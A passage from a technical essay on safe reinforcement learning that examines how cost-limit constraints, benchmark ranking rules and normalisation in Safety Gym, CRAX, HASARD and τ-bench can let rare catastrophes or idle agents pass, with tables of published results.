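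The reply is that cost functions can also come from human data. This shows that constraints are compatible with learning from people, but not that they help, so the 2019 paper adds another argument. Learning algorithms tend to need less data when they can use something known about the problem's structure, because they have fewer possible solutions to search through. Dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do provides this kind of knowledge. The paper combines this argument with its conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than rewards do.

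Danger zones have the same cost in Safety Gym's Goal, Button and Push tasks, so a cost function learned from people's judgements in one task could plausibly serve in the other two. But nobody could state the prohibition on pressing wrong buttons without mentioning the task, because a button is a hazard while it is unlit and becomes the goal when it lights up. The armour in HASARD is a clearer case where reuse fails, because a rule against touching it would ruin the lava task. The argument for reusing cost functions works for prohibitions that don't depend on the task. The paper's own example, "do not physically strike a human", is about as favourable as one could pick, though even that rule would need an exception for a robot that gives massages.

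Ray and colleagues suggest using Safety Gym to study agents that learn safety requirements from human data. People would watch the robot and judge its behaviour, and the robot would have to learn from their judgements that the circles matter. The tester could withhold the written cost function from the robot and use it only for scoring, as a hidden performance function. The tester could also count knocks to the free vase, which the written cost function leaves out. The robot might learn to go round the vase if the people watching disliked seeing it fall over.

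## What staying within a cost limit allows

Even if a cost function left nothing out, an average wouldn't show how cost varies from one episode to the next. Suppose two robots run in episodes of 1,000 steps, each step in a danger zone adds 1 to the cost, and the limit on average cost is 25. The steady robot spends exactly 25 steps in danger zones in every episode. The erratic robot spends none in 95 per cent of its episodes and 500 in the rest. Its average cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 500 = 25, so both robots meet the limit with the same average cost.

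The limit restricts how often high-cost episodes can occur. Because cost is never negative, at most a fraction 25/k of episodes can have a cost of k or more. At most 5 per cent can therefore have a cost of 500 or more, and the erratic robot reaches that maximum. For a cost of 1,000 the maximum is 2.5 per cent, so a robot may spend one episode in 40 entirely inside danger zones if it stays out of them in the other 39. For costs of 25 or below the maximum is 100 per cent, so a robot can stay within the limit and still violate the constraint in every episode.

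Training won't necessarily prevent such extremes, because the formal problem can favour them, as the weighted-coin example showed. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) also argue that an optimal solution to CMDPs in general may mix rare catastrophes with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) counted how often trained agents exceed the limit in single episodes. On two Safety Gym tasks, they set a limit of 10 per cent on the average share of unsafe steps, and called an episode dangerous if its own share was higher. PPO-Lagrangian, driving the Car robot in the Goal task, met the limit with an average of 9.8 per cent, but 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. The other three Lagrangian results were slightly over the limit, with averages between 10.5 and 12.3 per cent, and had between 52 and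 69 dangerous episodes.

If training pushes the average cost up to the limit and episodes fall evenly on either side of it, about half of them should exceed it. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because an episode with 101 unsafe steps in 1,000 is dangerous by this definition and one with 100 is not.

Ma and colleagues' own method, which applies the limit separately to each starting situation, had only 3 and 8 dangerous episodes per 100 on the two tasks. But its return in the Goal task was 7.5, against PPO-Lagrangian's 11.0. Its average share of unsafe steps was also lower, at about 6 per cent, which may account for some of the reduction in dangerous episodes. Training PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 6 per cent and counting its episodes above 10 per cent would test this.

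### Other ways to write the constraint

Let C be the cost of one episode, which varies from run to run. The usual constraint is E[C] ≤ d. A chance constraint instead limits how often an episode goes over:

P[C > d] ≤ δ

where δ is a small probability such as 0.01. To meet this constraint efficiently, an agent needs to know how much of its allowance it has already used, and a reactive policy may have no way of telling. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on a record of the episode so far as well as on the current state.

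A stricter chance constraint limits the probability of any violation at all, P[C > 0] ≤ δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, requires the robot to stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects this to expected cost. If each unsafe step costs 1, then

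P[C > 0] ≤ E[C]

because every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A cost limit of 0.05 would therefore ensure that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain a violation. A limit of 25 ensures nothing of the kind, as no probability exceeds 1 anyway. The inequality doesn't work in reverse either: the erratic robot has a violation in only 5 per cent of episodes, but its expected cost is 25.

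Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 10 per cent, the formula is

CVaR₀.₁(C) = minimum over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / 0.1 }

where the best z is the cost that separates the worst tenth from the rest. Half of the erratic robot's worst tenth cost 500 and the other half cost nothing, so its CVaR is 250. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe when this figure is within the budget, and use it to look for policies that pass on average but fail in their worst episodes. (Notation varies. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the subscript is the share of episodes left out, so the same quantity would be CVaR₀.₉.)

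The constraint in *Feasible Actor-Critic* limits the expected cost from each starting state, but only for states from which some policy could comply. Ma and colleagues explain the exception with a braking car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle, it will crash under any policy.

Applied to the two robots, these constraints and the hard constraint come out like this:

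| Constraint | Formula | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| Chance of exceeding the budget | P[C > 25] ≤ 0.01 | Passes (0) | Fails (0.05) |
| CVaR | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25 | Passes (25) | Fails (250) |
| Expected cost from each start | E[C from s] ≤ 25 for every feasible s | Passes (25) | Depends on the cause |
| Chance of any violation | P[C > 0] ≤ 0.1 | Fails (1) | Passes (0.05) |
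| Hard constraint | P[C > 0] = 0 | Fails (1) | Fails (0.05) |

Whether the erratic robot meets the limit on each start depends on why it has bad episodes. If it always goes wrong on certain floor layouts, its expected cost on those layouts is 500 and it fails. If it has the same 5 per cent chance of going wrong on every layout, its expected cost is 25 everywhere and it passes.

The steady robot passes the CVaR test and fails the test for any violation, while the erratic robot does the opposite. Which robot is safer depends on what happens when a robot enters a zone. If the zones emit a little radiation that is harmless in small doses, the steady robot is better. If entering a zone means stepping on someone's foot, the steady robot does so in every episode and the erratic robot in one out of 20.

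### When one violation is too many

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive cost limit is the wrong specification wherever any violation is catastrophic, such as a robot colliding with a person. They also object that a positive limit easily becomes another setting to tune. When they gave existing algorithms a limit of 15 instead of 0, agents on easier tasks used the extra allowance and became much less safe, without earning much more reward.

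On paper, a hard constraint needs no new formalism. Since cost is never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that violations have probability zero, so one can simply set d to 0. The difficulty is in training. With a limit of zero, the Lagrangian rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η · C(π))

and because C(π) is never negative, the price λ can only rise or stay where it is. If it goes too high it never comes back down, which can leave the agent overcautious for good. CPO runs into a different problem. While its policy is over the limit and no nearby policy complies, its updates reduce cost and ignore reward. With a limit of zero, it can spend much of its training in that state.

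The method in *SB-TRPO* demands less of each update. It works out how far a small change to the policy could reduce cost, requires 75 per cent of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise return. Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of zero. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the hardest version of Goal:

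| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |

SB-TRPO would pass the usual evaluation here because its average cost of 18 is well below the limit of 25. Yet 32 per cent of its episodes contain a violation, and those episodes average about 56 unsafe steps each. CPO was safer but did so badly at the task that its return was negative. SB-TRPO avoided all violations in 98 to 100 per cent of episodes on the speed-limit and Circle tasks, but in only 71 to 79 per cent on Push. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards before using SB-TRPO in practice.

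They suspect that sparse cost signals are part of the cause, which fits an earlier result. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept committing violations in Safety Gym when the cost limit was zero. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. A limit of −1 brought CPO to zero violations but greatly reduced its reward, and negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

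A cost of 0 or 1 gives the agent no warning as it approaches a danger zone, so in *AutoCost*, He and colleagues searched for an extra cost function to use in training, in the form of a neural network with only 41 parameters. They trained agents with 50 random candidates, kept the 10% that led to the fewest real violations, altered those at random and repeated the process. With the final function, agents recorded no violations in any test environment and earned about as much reward as before. Each of those environments had a single type of hazard, whereas Wagner and colleagues used the most crowded layouts, so the two sets of results are compatible. *AutoCost* also shows that the best cost function for training may differ from the one used for scoring.

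HASARD has optional hard constraints that change the rules of the game. One touch of lava kills the agent and ends the episode, and an agent that overloads itself drops all its weapons. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian under these rules at the easiest level, and its reward fell to almost nothing in five of the six tasks. In the lava task, it fell from 42.4 under the ordinary limit to 1.15. The environments are designed so that agents can always avoid costs, so the low rewards reflect a failure to learn. The constraints punished exploration so severely that the agent became too cautious. Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the cost budget to zero, but leave this for future work.

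The exception was the descent into the cave, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 194, more than the 147 it earned with an ordinary limit. According to the paper, PPO-Lagrangian learned to reach the bottom without a single fall, but its average cost was 0.65. PPO, which jumps straight off, had an average cost of exactly 10. If 10 is the cost of one fatal fall, roughly one PPO-Lagrangian episode in 15 still ended in a fall.

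The new rules also affect reward, so this experiment is not a pure test of a zero limit. Plain PPO gets no cost signal, yet it learned not to pick up the heaviest weapons, because doing so meant losing everything else. As in the muddy danger zone, reward alone was enough to discourage the violation.

The two papers differ on autonomous vehicles. Wagner and colleagues include speed and distance limits in safety-critical zones among the constraints a vehicle must never violate. Tomilin and colleagues argue that perfect safety is unattainable on the road because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect. They reserve the zero limit for cases like nuclear reactor control. I think the disagreement mostly disappears once the constraint is specified.

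A car can satisfy a hard constraint on speed because it controls its own speed, but it may be unable to satisfy one on collisions because it doesn't control whether someone steps out 30 metres ahead. A designer could prohibit speeding outright and set a very low limit on the probability of a collision.

### Where an average is the right constraint

Averages suit some costs. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for wear and resource use. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) call a cumulative budget natural for fuel or total exposure. For these costs, only the total matters, so a saving at one time makes up for an excess at another. Suppose a company pays the electricity bill for 1,000 delivery robots. If one robot uses 10 units more than usual and another uses 10 fewer, the bill is the same,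 and a strict limit on every trip would sacrifice deliveries with no benefit.

One of Wagner and colleagues' own examples fits less well. They mention a robot that has to complete its mission before its battery runs out, but unused charge from one mission can't be carried over to another. Suppose the robot needs half a battery on each of 19 missions and two full batteries on the twentieth. It needs an average of 0.575 of a battery, which is within capacity, but it still gets stranded on the twentieth mission. The right constraint is P[C ≤ d] = 1, which keeps the total within the budget in every episode and which Wachi and colleagues include in their list.

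Other limits don't work like budgets even within an episode. Milosevic and colleagues study a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles. The forces on its joints and feet should stay within limits, and a minute of soft steps doesn't make up for overloading a knee. Their method replaces the running total with a probability of survival. After a step with violation c, the episode is treated as continuing with probability e^(−kc), where k is a constant. Ignoring discounting, the probability of surviving a whole episode is E[e^(−kC)], where C is the episode's total violation. With k at 0.1, this probability is about 8 per cent for the steady robot and 95 per cent for the erratic one.

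A survival requirement cannot replace a cost limit, though. If the erratic robot's bad episodes had 1,000 unsafe steps instead of 500, its expected cost would double to 50, but its survival probability would still be 95 per cent. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that expected cost can grow without bound while survival probability stays the same.

### Controlling the worst episodes

An agent can also learn to limit its worst episodes directly. *SteinGate* (2026) does this by applying a function to each episode's cost before averaging, so that the designer can choose which part of the distribution matters. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a simple function of this kind, the excess over a budget b:

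E[max(0, C − b)]

Every episode below the budget contributes zero, so these episodes can't offset those over it. Their agent also observes a running total of its cost and receives the budget as an input. They compared this constraint with the usual one on the easier Goal task with the Car robot, using five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each. The budget in testing was 25.

| Constraint | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
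|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Random, 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average excess | Random, 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average excess | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The agent in the top row passes with an average cost of 24.4 but goes over the budget in more than a third of its episodes. Constraining the excess cut that share to less than a tenth and reduced return by 2 per cent. With training on a single budget, overruns almost vanished, but return fell by 18 per cent. Overruns can therefore be limited on this task, but the loss of return depends a good deal on how the agent trains.

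Because the budget is an input, a tester can change it after training and see whether the agent responds, which is impossible with a standard policy. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires did this, return rose with the budget. They also tried setting separate budgets, which Safety Gym's cost signals make possible. On the harder Goal task, with separate budgets of 15 for danger zones, touching vases and moving vases, the agent earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The version with a single budget earned a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

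### Violations during training

A finished policy with no violations may have committed a great many while it was learning. Ray and colleagues wrote that robots working with people should never injure anyone while exploring, and OpenAI presented Safety Gym as a way to measure progress towards agents that "respect safety constraints while training". The suite's measure for this is the cost rate:

cost rate = total cost over all of training / total number of training steps

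Suppose two robots each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The first has a cost of 65 per episode for 2,000 episodes and 25 from then on, so its total cost is 330,000 and its cost rate is 0.033 per step. The second stays at 65 for 8,000 episodes before dropping to 25, so its total is 570,000 and its cost rate is 0.057. The finished policies have the same average cost, but the second robot committed 240,000 more violations during training.

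Whether those violations matter depends on where they happen. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or some other controlled setting, and do not address safety during training. In a simulator, 570,000 unsafe steps hurt nobody. But Ray and colleagues expected that some things, such as interaction with people, would be hard to simulate, and in real-world training even the lower figure would be intolerable.

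Few of the standard methods guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works on reinforcement learning under a limit on expected total cost, and credit only one with a theoretical guarantee for this period. Their table shows no guarantee for CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, either during training or after it. Of the eight works they list that set a hard limit on every step, seven have guarantees for both periods. However, He and colleagues note that methods which correct unsafe actions usually need a model of how the robot moves or other prior knowledge.

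Like average cost, the cost rate is an average, so it doesn't show how unsafe steps are distributed. A robot that enters a danger zone for one step on 50 separate occasions has the same rate as one that stays in a zone for 50 steps in a row. In 2024, researchers proposed a measure that distinguishes the two. It takes the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, L, and tracks the average, E[L], during training. The first robot scores 1 and the second scores 50.

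Measuring how long violations last is informative when harm builds up over time, as with heat, or when testing whether an exploring agent can recover from a violation. For collisions, it can be badly misleading. A robot that runs into gremlins 20 times, for one step each time, scores 1, while a robot that waits with its edge just inside a danger zone scores 30.

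## Passing by doing little, or where task and constraint do not conflict

A robot that never moves usually has zero cost and zero return, so its score depends on how a benchmark combines the two.

### The ranking rule

Because Ray and colleagues rank every agent over the cost limit below every agent within it, an idle robot can outrank a capable one. Suppose the idle robot has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, while the capable robot has a return of 30 and a cost of 26, which is one unsafe step over the limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps. The idle robot ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if the capable robot's return were 3,000.

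If the capable robot reduced its cost to 20, it still wouldn't clearly beat an idle robot that stood still throughout training. Among agents within the limit, one dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one. The capable robot has a better return, but its cost rate is almost certainly worse than the idle robot's, which is zero, so neither dominates the other. To dominate the idle robot, an agent would have to learn the task without taking a single unsafe step.

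There is a good case for a strict rule. If the limit marks the most harm that anyone should accept, nobody should use a robot that exceeds it, and a parked robot is better than one that does its task well but runs people over. Letting a high return make up for exceeding the limit would also bring back the fixed penalty and the difficulty of choosing its size.

But this defence works only if the limit is based on the harm involved and measurements are precise enough to separate agents near it. The limit of 25 is only a convention. On the easiest level of CRAX's Goal task, a constrained method called FOCOPS earned 37.2 at an average cost of 25.1, just over the limit, and so ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. It would be odd to choose between two real robots on a difference of 0.2. Ray and colleagues themselves say that different situations call for different comparison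 rules.

The formal problem is to find the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy the constraint, so an idle policy can comply without solving the problem. Accordingly, results tables often mark the highest return among agents within the limit. An idle agent can come first in such a table only if every agent with a higher return exceeds the limit, which does happen.

### Low cost and hardly any return

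Ji and colleagues compared PPO with eight constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium. They divide each return by PPO's and each cost by the limit of 25, so a return of 1 matches PPO and a cost above 1 breaks the limit. In DoggoGoal1 a four-legged robot has to reach goals, and in PointButton1 a simple robot has to press lit buttons:

| Algorithm | DoggoGoal1 return | DoggoGoal1 cost | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 cost |
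|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 6.06 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| RCPO | 0.16 | 2.08 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| PCPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.19 |
| CUP | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.26 |
| FOCOPS | 0.04 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 1.53 |

(TRPO is trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. CPPO-PID is the Lagrangian method with the controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed.)

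In DoggoGoal1, CPPO-PID, PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian all had no cost, but the first two had no return and PPO-Lagrangian had only 5 per cent of PPO's. The ranking rule puts all three above RCPO, which earned 16 per cent of PPO's return at a cost of about 52. An agent can earn more than any of these four and stay within the cost limit, since CPO earned 30 per cent at half the allowed cost.

A robot with a return of 0.00 may still have moved. The Goal task rewards progress towards the goal, so walking back and forth gives a return near zero. CUP's robot had no return either, but its cost was 90 per cent of the limit, so it must have spent time somewhere unsafe.

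In PointButton1, CPPO-PID was the only method within the cost limit, and its return was 0.00. Judged by highest return within the limit, that is the best result on the task, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which earned 27 per cent of PPO's return at a cost of about 32, counts as a failure. The other Button tasks are similar. No compliant method earned more than a tenth of PPO's return on any of the five, and on one no method complied.

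An agent can pass with a lower return than it would get by staying still. In RacecarPush1, where a model car pushes a box, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.00 and a return of −0.40. The reward depends on changes in distance, so a stationary car would have scored zero. On the same task, CPO reached 94 per cent of PPO's return with a cost of 13 per cent of the limit.

Results like these suggest a failure of training more than a demanding constraint. Liu and colleagues proved that when risky behaviour increases return, the best compliant policy uses its whole allowance. In DoggoGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian used none of its allowance, and its return was 95 per cent lower than PPO's.

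Safety Gym's results show the same thing on a larger scale. Ray and colleagues calculate their percentages of PPO's figures like this:

normalised return = R(π) / R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, C(π) − d) / (C(PPO) − d)

If PPO has a cost of 65 on some task and another agent has a cost of 26, the other agent's violation is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Ray and colleagues accept an average violation within noise of zero, so on their reading PPO-Lagrangian, at 2.6 per cent over all 18 tasks, more or less complies and CPO, at 59 per cent, does not. Splitting the averages by robot makes PPO-Lagrangian look less impressive. Each cell gives the return, with the violation in brackets:

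| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.8% (5.4%) | 37.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (2.1%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 56.5% (1.4%) | 37.4% (2.2%) | 5.4% (1.9%) |
| CPO | 100.5% (35.3%) | 79.4% (36.1%) | 55.2% (106.5%) |

PPO-Lagrangian's overall return of 24 per cent averages about 36 per cent on the two simpler robots and zero on the four-legged one. PPO did learn to control the four-legged robot, so the robot's body doesn't fully explain PPO-Lagrangian's zero return. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe walking and call for more research on the problem.

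One plausible reason is timing. A robot stumbles before it learns to walk, and if it stumbles into danger zones, the penalty for entering them rises before the robot has learned to earn much reward. An experiment by Tomilin and colleagues partly supports this. At the hardest level of CRAX, they trained some agents with PPO first and introduced the constraint halfway through. On a task where a two-legged robot walks past danger zones, these agents made better use of their allowance than agents trained under the constraint from the start, which were overly cautious. But the approach did not help on the Goal task, and on a task with a robotic arm, all but one of the methods ended up over the limit.

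Standing still would fail on the hardest level of CRAX's task with the six-legged robot, because the robot must keep four feet off the floor and otherwise incurs a cost at every step. Five methods nevertheless complied, with average costs between 1.1 and 1.6 and returns between 0.0 and 0.1. The robot may have kept costs low by falling over, since an episode ends when its body leaves a permitted range of heights, and a short episode has few steps on which to incur cost. Episode lengths would show whether this happened. P3O, the method with a return of 0.1, is credited with a "win" on this task, one of its three at that level.

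Across all tasks and levels, PPO-Lagrangian was safe 96 per cent of the time, more often than any other method, but it had the highest safe return in only two of the 24 cases. P3O was safe 71 per cent of the time and had the highest safe return in eight cases.

### Passing without a cost signal

An agent can also ignore the constraint completely, do the task well and still comply. PPO does not use the cost in CRAX, yet it stayed within the limit on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, and on one of them it had the highest return of any method. At the second level it complied on one task, again with the highest return, and at the hardest level it complied on none.

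One of the two easy tasks is the two-legged walk, where the danger zones can be up to 6 metres apart. PPO's average cost there was 15.0. In the other, a humanoid robot has to move forward under an invisible ceiling. With the ceiling at 1.30 metres, PPO ranked first, with a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2. Lowering the ceiling to 1.15 metres raised PPO's cost to 52.1.

Tomilin and colleagues point out that the limit makes no difference on these two tasks at the easiest level, but the tasks still count towards each method's safety percentage. PPOSauté, which shows the agent its remaining budget, was safe on three of the eight tasks, or 38 per cent. Two of those three were the tasks that PPO also passed. Without them, PPOSauté was safe on one task out of six, or 17 per cent, and PPO on none.

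In theory, PPO-Lagrangian should match PPO on both of these tasks, because its penalty on cost starts at zero and should stay there. On the walking task it came fairly close, with a return of 8,974 to PPO's 8,262. Under the ceiling it earned only 2,793, about half as much as PPO, with a cost of 6.4, far below the limit of 25. Chance differences between training runs could account for some of this. Another possible cause is that CRAX's version of the method compares cost per step with the limit divided by the full length of an episode. If a humanoid has a high cost per step and falls early, the penalty could then rise and lower the return, even though the episode's total cost never reaches 25.

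PPO's compliance doesn't prove that the task and the constraint are compatible, since PPO may have failed to find ways to earn more reward by breaking the limit. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC, another algorithm that ignores cost, and it exceeded the limit in the ceiling task at the same level.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the size and number of danger zones in Safety Gym. They set the cost limit to zero and compared PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO with a safeguard of their own, which tries out the robot's intended action in the simulator and replaces it if it is unsafe. These are their results for the Goal task, with PPO's cost and return both set to 1:

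| Danger zones | Cost of PPO-Lagrangian | Cost of CPO | Return with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, size 0.05 | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| One, size 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| Four, size 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Four, size 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

With one small zone, the constrained methods were no safer than PPO. Zhao and colleagues describe the three methods' costs as nearly the same. This understates how much PPO-Lagrangian's cost differed from the others, though when costs are small, a few extra steps in the zone make a large percentage difference. All three methods would have passed any limit set above their costs, and the scores would have shown nothing about the constraint's effect.

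The safeguard had zero cost in every row, so the last column shows roughly how much return the robot lost by staying safe. With one zone of either size, the safeguarded robot earned slightly more than PPO. With four large zones it earned about a tenth less, and in a version where it also had to push a box, 27 per cent less. The task and the constraint therefore conflict in the crowded layouts, but negligibly in the sparse ones.

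Sparse layouts don't seem to be a general problem in the suites that most papers use. In Ji and colleagues' main table for single agents, PPO exceeded the cost limit on all 26 tasks. Its cost ranged from 1.31 times the limit, when the four-legged robot pushed a box, to 38 times the limit, when the humanoid did the speed-limit task. The humanoid was speeding for about 960 of 1,000 steps. An agent that complies on these tasks has at least done something that PPO, trained on reward alone, did not.

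### PPO's return is not a ceiling

It is tempting to read PPO's return as the most that anyone could earn by ignoring safety, and the rest of the table as the price of safety. That would be right if PPO found the best policy. Every compliant policy is also one of the policies available to an agent with no constraint, so

highest return of any policy ≥ highest return of any compliant policy

A constrained agent that earns more than PPO therefore shows that PPO did not reach the highest possible return. In PointPush1, where the simple robot pushes a box, RCPO earned 5.30 times PPO's return at 94 per cent of the cost limit. CUP and CPO both earned more than twice PPO's return at 80 per cent of the limit. CRAX has similar cases, such as the second level of its Goal task, where FOCOPS earned a return of 73.3 within the limit while PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3.

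These results make it less reassuring that PPO exceeds the limit everywhere. A constraint conflicts with a task only if breaking it improves performance on the task. PPO's cost in PointPush1 was 2.31 times the limit, but the extra violations evidently didn't help it, since RCPO did far better without them. PPO may have wandered through danger zones because it was bad at pushing boxes. A stronger unconstrained agent might still find a risky policy that beats RCPO, and only that would show that the task tests a tradeoff.

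Dividing by PPO's return also distorts averages. If PPO earns very little on a task, another algorithm's modest return becomes a huge ratio. RCPO's average ratio over the 20 navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' table is 0.78, but without PointPush1 it is 0.55. On most of these tasks, RCPO keeps less than 60 per cent of PPO's return.

Measuring return against PPO also favours methods built on TRPO. On Safety Gym's six constrained tasks for the Point robot, TRPO with no cost signal earned 1.44 times as much as PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 56.5 per cent of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian 34.8 per cent, but TRPO-Lagrangian earned only about 39 per cent of TRPO's return. CPO, which is also built on TRPO, earned about as much as PPO but only about 70 per cent as much as TRPO. Much of the gap between the two Lagrangian methods therefore comes from their underlying algorithms rather than from how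 they handle the constraint.

### An agent that does nothing

Tests of language model agents have had the same problem with inaction. One of them, τ-bench, gives an agent requests from simulated airline or shop customers and tools for changing bookings and orders. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these, and the test checks this by seeing whether the database is unchanged at the end.

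An agent that gives only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks it beat an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which passed 35 per cent. They call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The empty-reply agent lacks that ability, and would also do nothing for a customer whose ticket could be changed.

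τ-bench counts refusing an improper request and carrying out a proper one towards the same success rate, so an agent that does nothing can score higher than one that tries. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks are less vulnerable to this problem because they report return and cost separately, which makes an idle robot's low return visible. Readers can't see that return when someone quotes only the percentage of tasks on which a method was safe.

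An idle robot would be easy to add to the results tables. It would show which tasks an agent can pass by standing still, and how much cost comes from things outside its control, such as moving objects that run into it. Zhu and colleagues include suitable baselines in their checklist for benchmark designers. The experiments that introduced Safety Gym included two agents that ignored the cost, but they had no baseline that ignored the task, such as an idle robot.

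## How cost and success are defined for several agents

An idle robot is harder to spot in a team. If two robots share a reward and one does all the work, the team's return can look respectable even though the other never moved. Similarly, a team's cost can be low because every robot is careful or because one robot stays out of the others' way. What a team's score reveals about its members therefore depends on which robots are assigned the cost of an unsafe event and whose cost limit applies.

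### The constrained Markov game

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov game, which extends the CMDP to n agents. At each step, agent i picks an action aᵢ, and all the actions together form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The agents share one reward, R(s, a), which depends on the state s and on what everybody does. Each agent has its own cost function and its own limit. In the version that Ji and colleagues use for Safety-Gymnasium, with one cost per agent and no discounting, the problem is:

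maximise E[Σ R(s, a)]

subject to E[Σ Cᵢ(s, aᵢ)] ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

The reward depends on the joint action a, but each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action aᵢ, not on what the others do at that step. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, each swerves or goes straight, and they crash only if both go straight. A cost based only on one driver's own action can't represent the crash, because going straight is safe if the other driver swerves and disastrous if the other goes straight too. In a longer task, the next state can record the crash, and the cost function can then assign the cost to both drivers one step late. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) avoids the problem by letting each agent's cost depend on the joint action.

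A bigger problem is that each cost limit applies to a single agent, so the team's total has no limit of its own unless the designer gives every agent the same team-wide cost. Ten robots limited to 25 unsafe steps each can take 250 in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

### Several agents in one body

Ji and colleagues' multi-agent results come from eight speed-limit tasks in which each agent controls part of one simulated body. In one task, one agent controls the front legs of a four-legged robot called Ant and another controls the back legs. In another task, each leg has its own agent. Reward and cost work as in the single-agent speed-limit tasks, but the environment assigns every agent the same cost, as Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) note in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*.

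The unconstrained baseline is MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced the two constrained methods: MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on cost whose weight changes during training, and MACPO, which builds on CPO. As in the single-agent results, returns are given as fractions of the baseline's return and costs as multiples of the limit.

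| Body and number of agents | MAPPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian return | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO return | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 35.76 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 | 38.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 39.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 | 39.23 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 | 22.58 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
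| Humanoid, 2 | 6.34 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Walker, 2 | 22.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| Swimmer, 2 | 4.08 | 0.70 | 2.39 | −0.10 | 0.83 |

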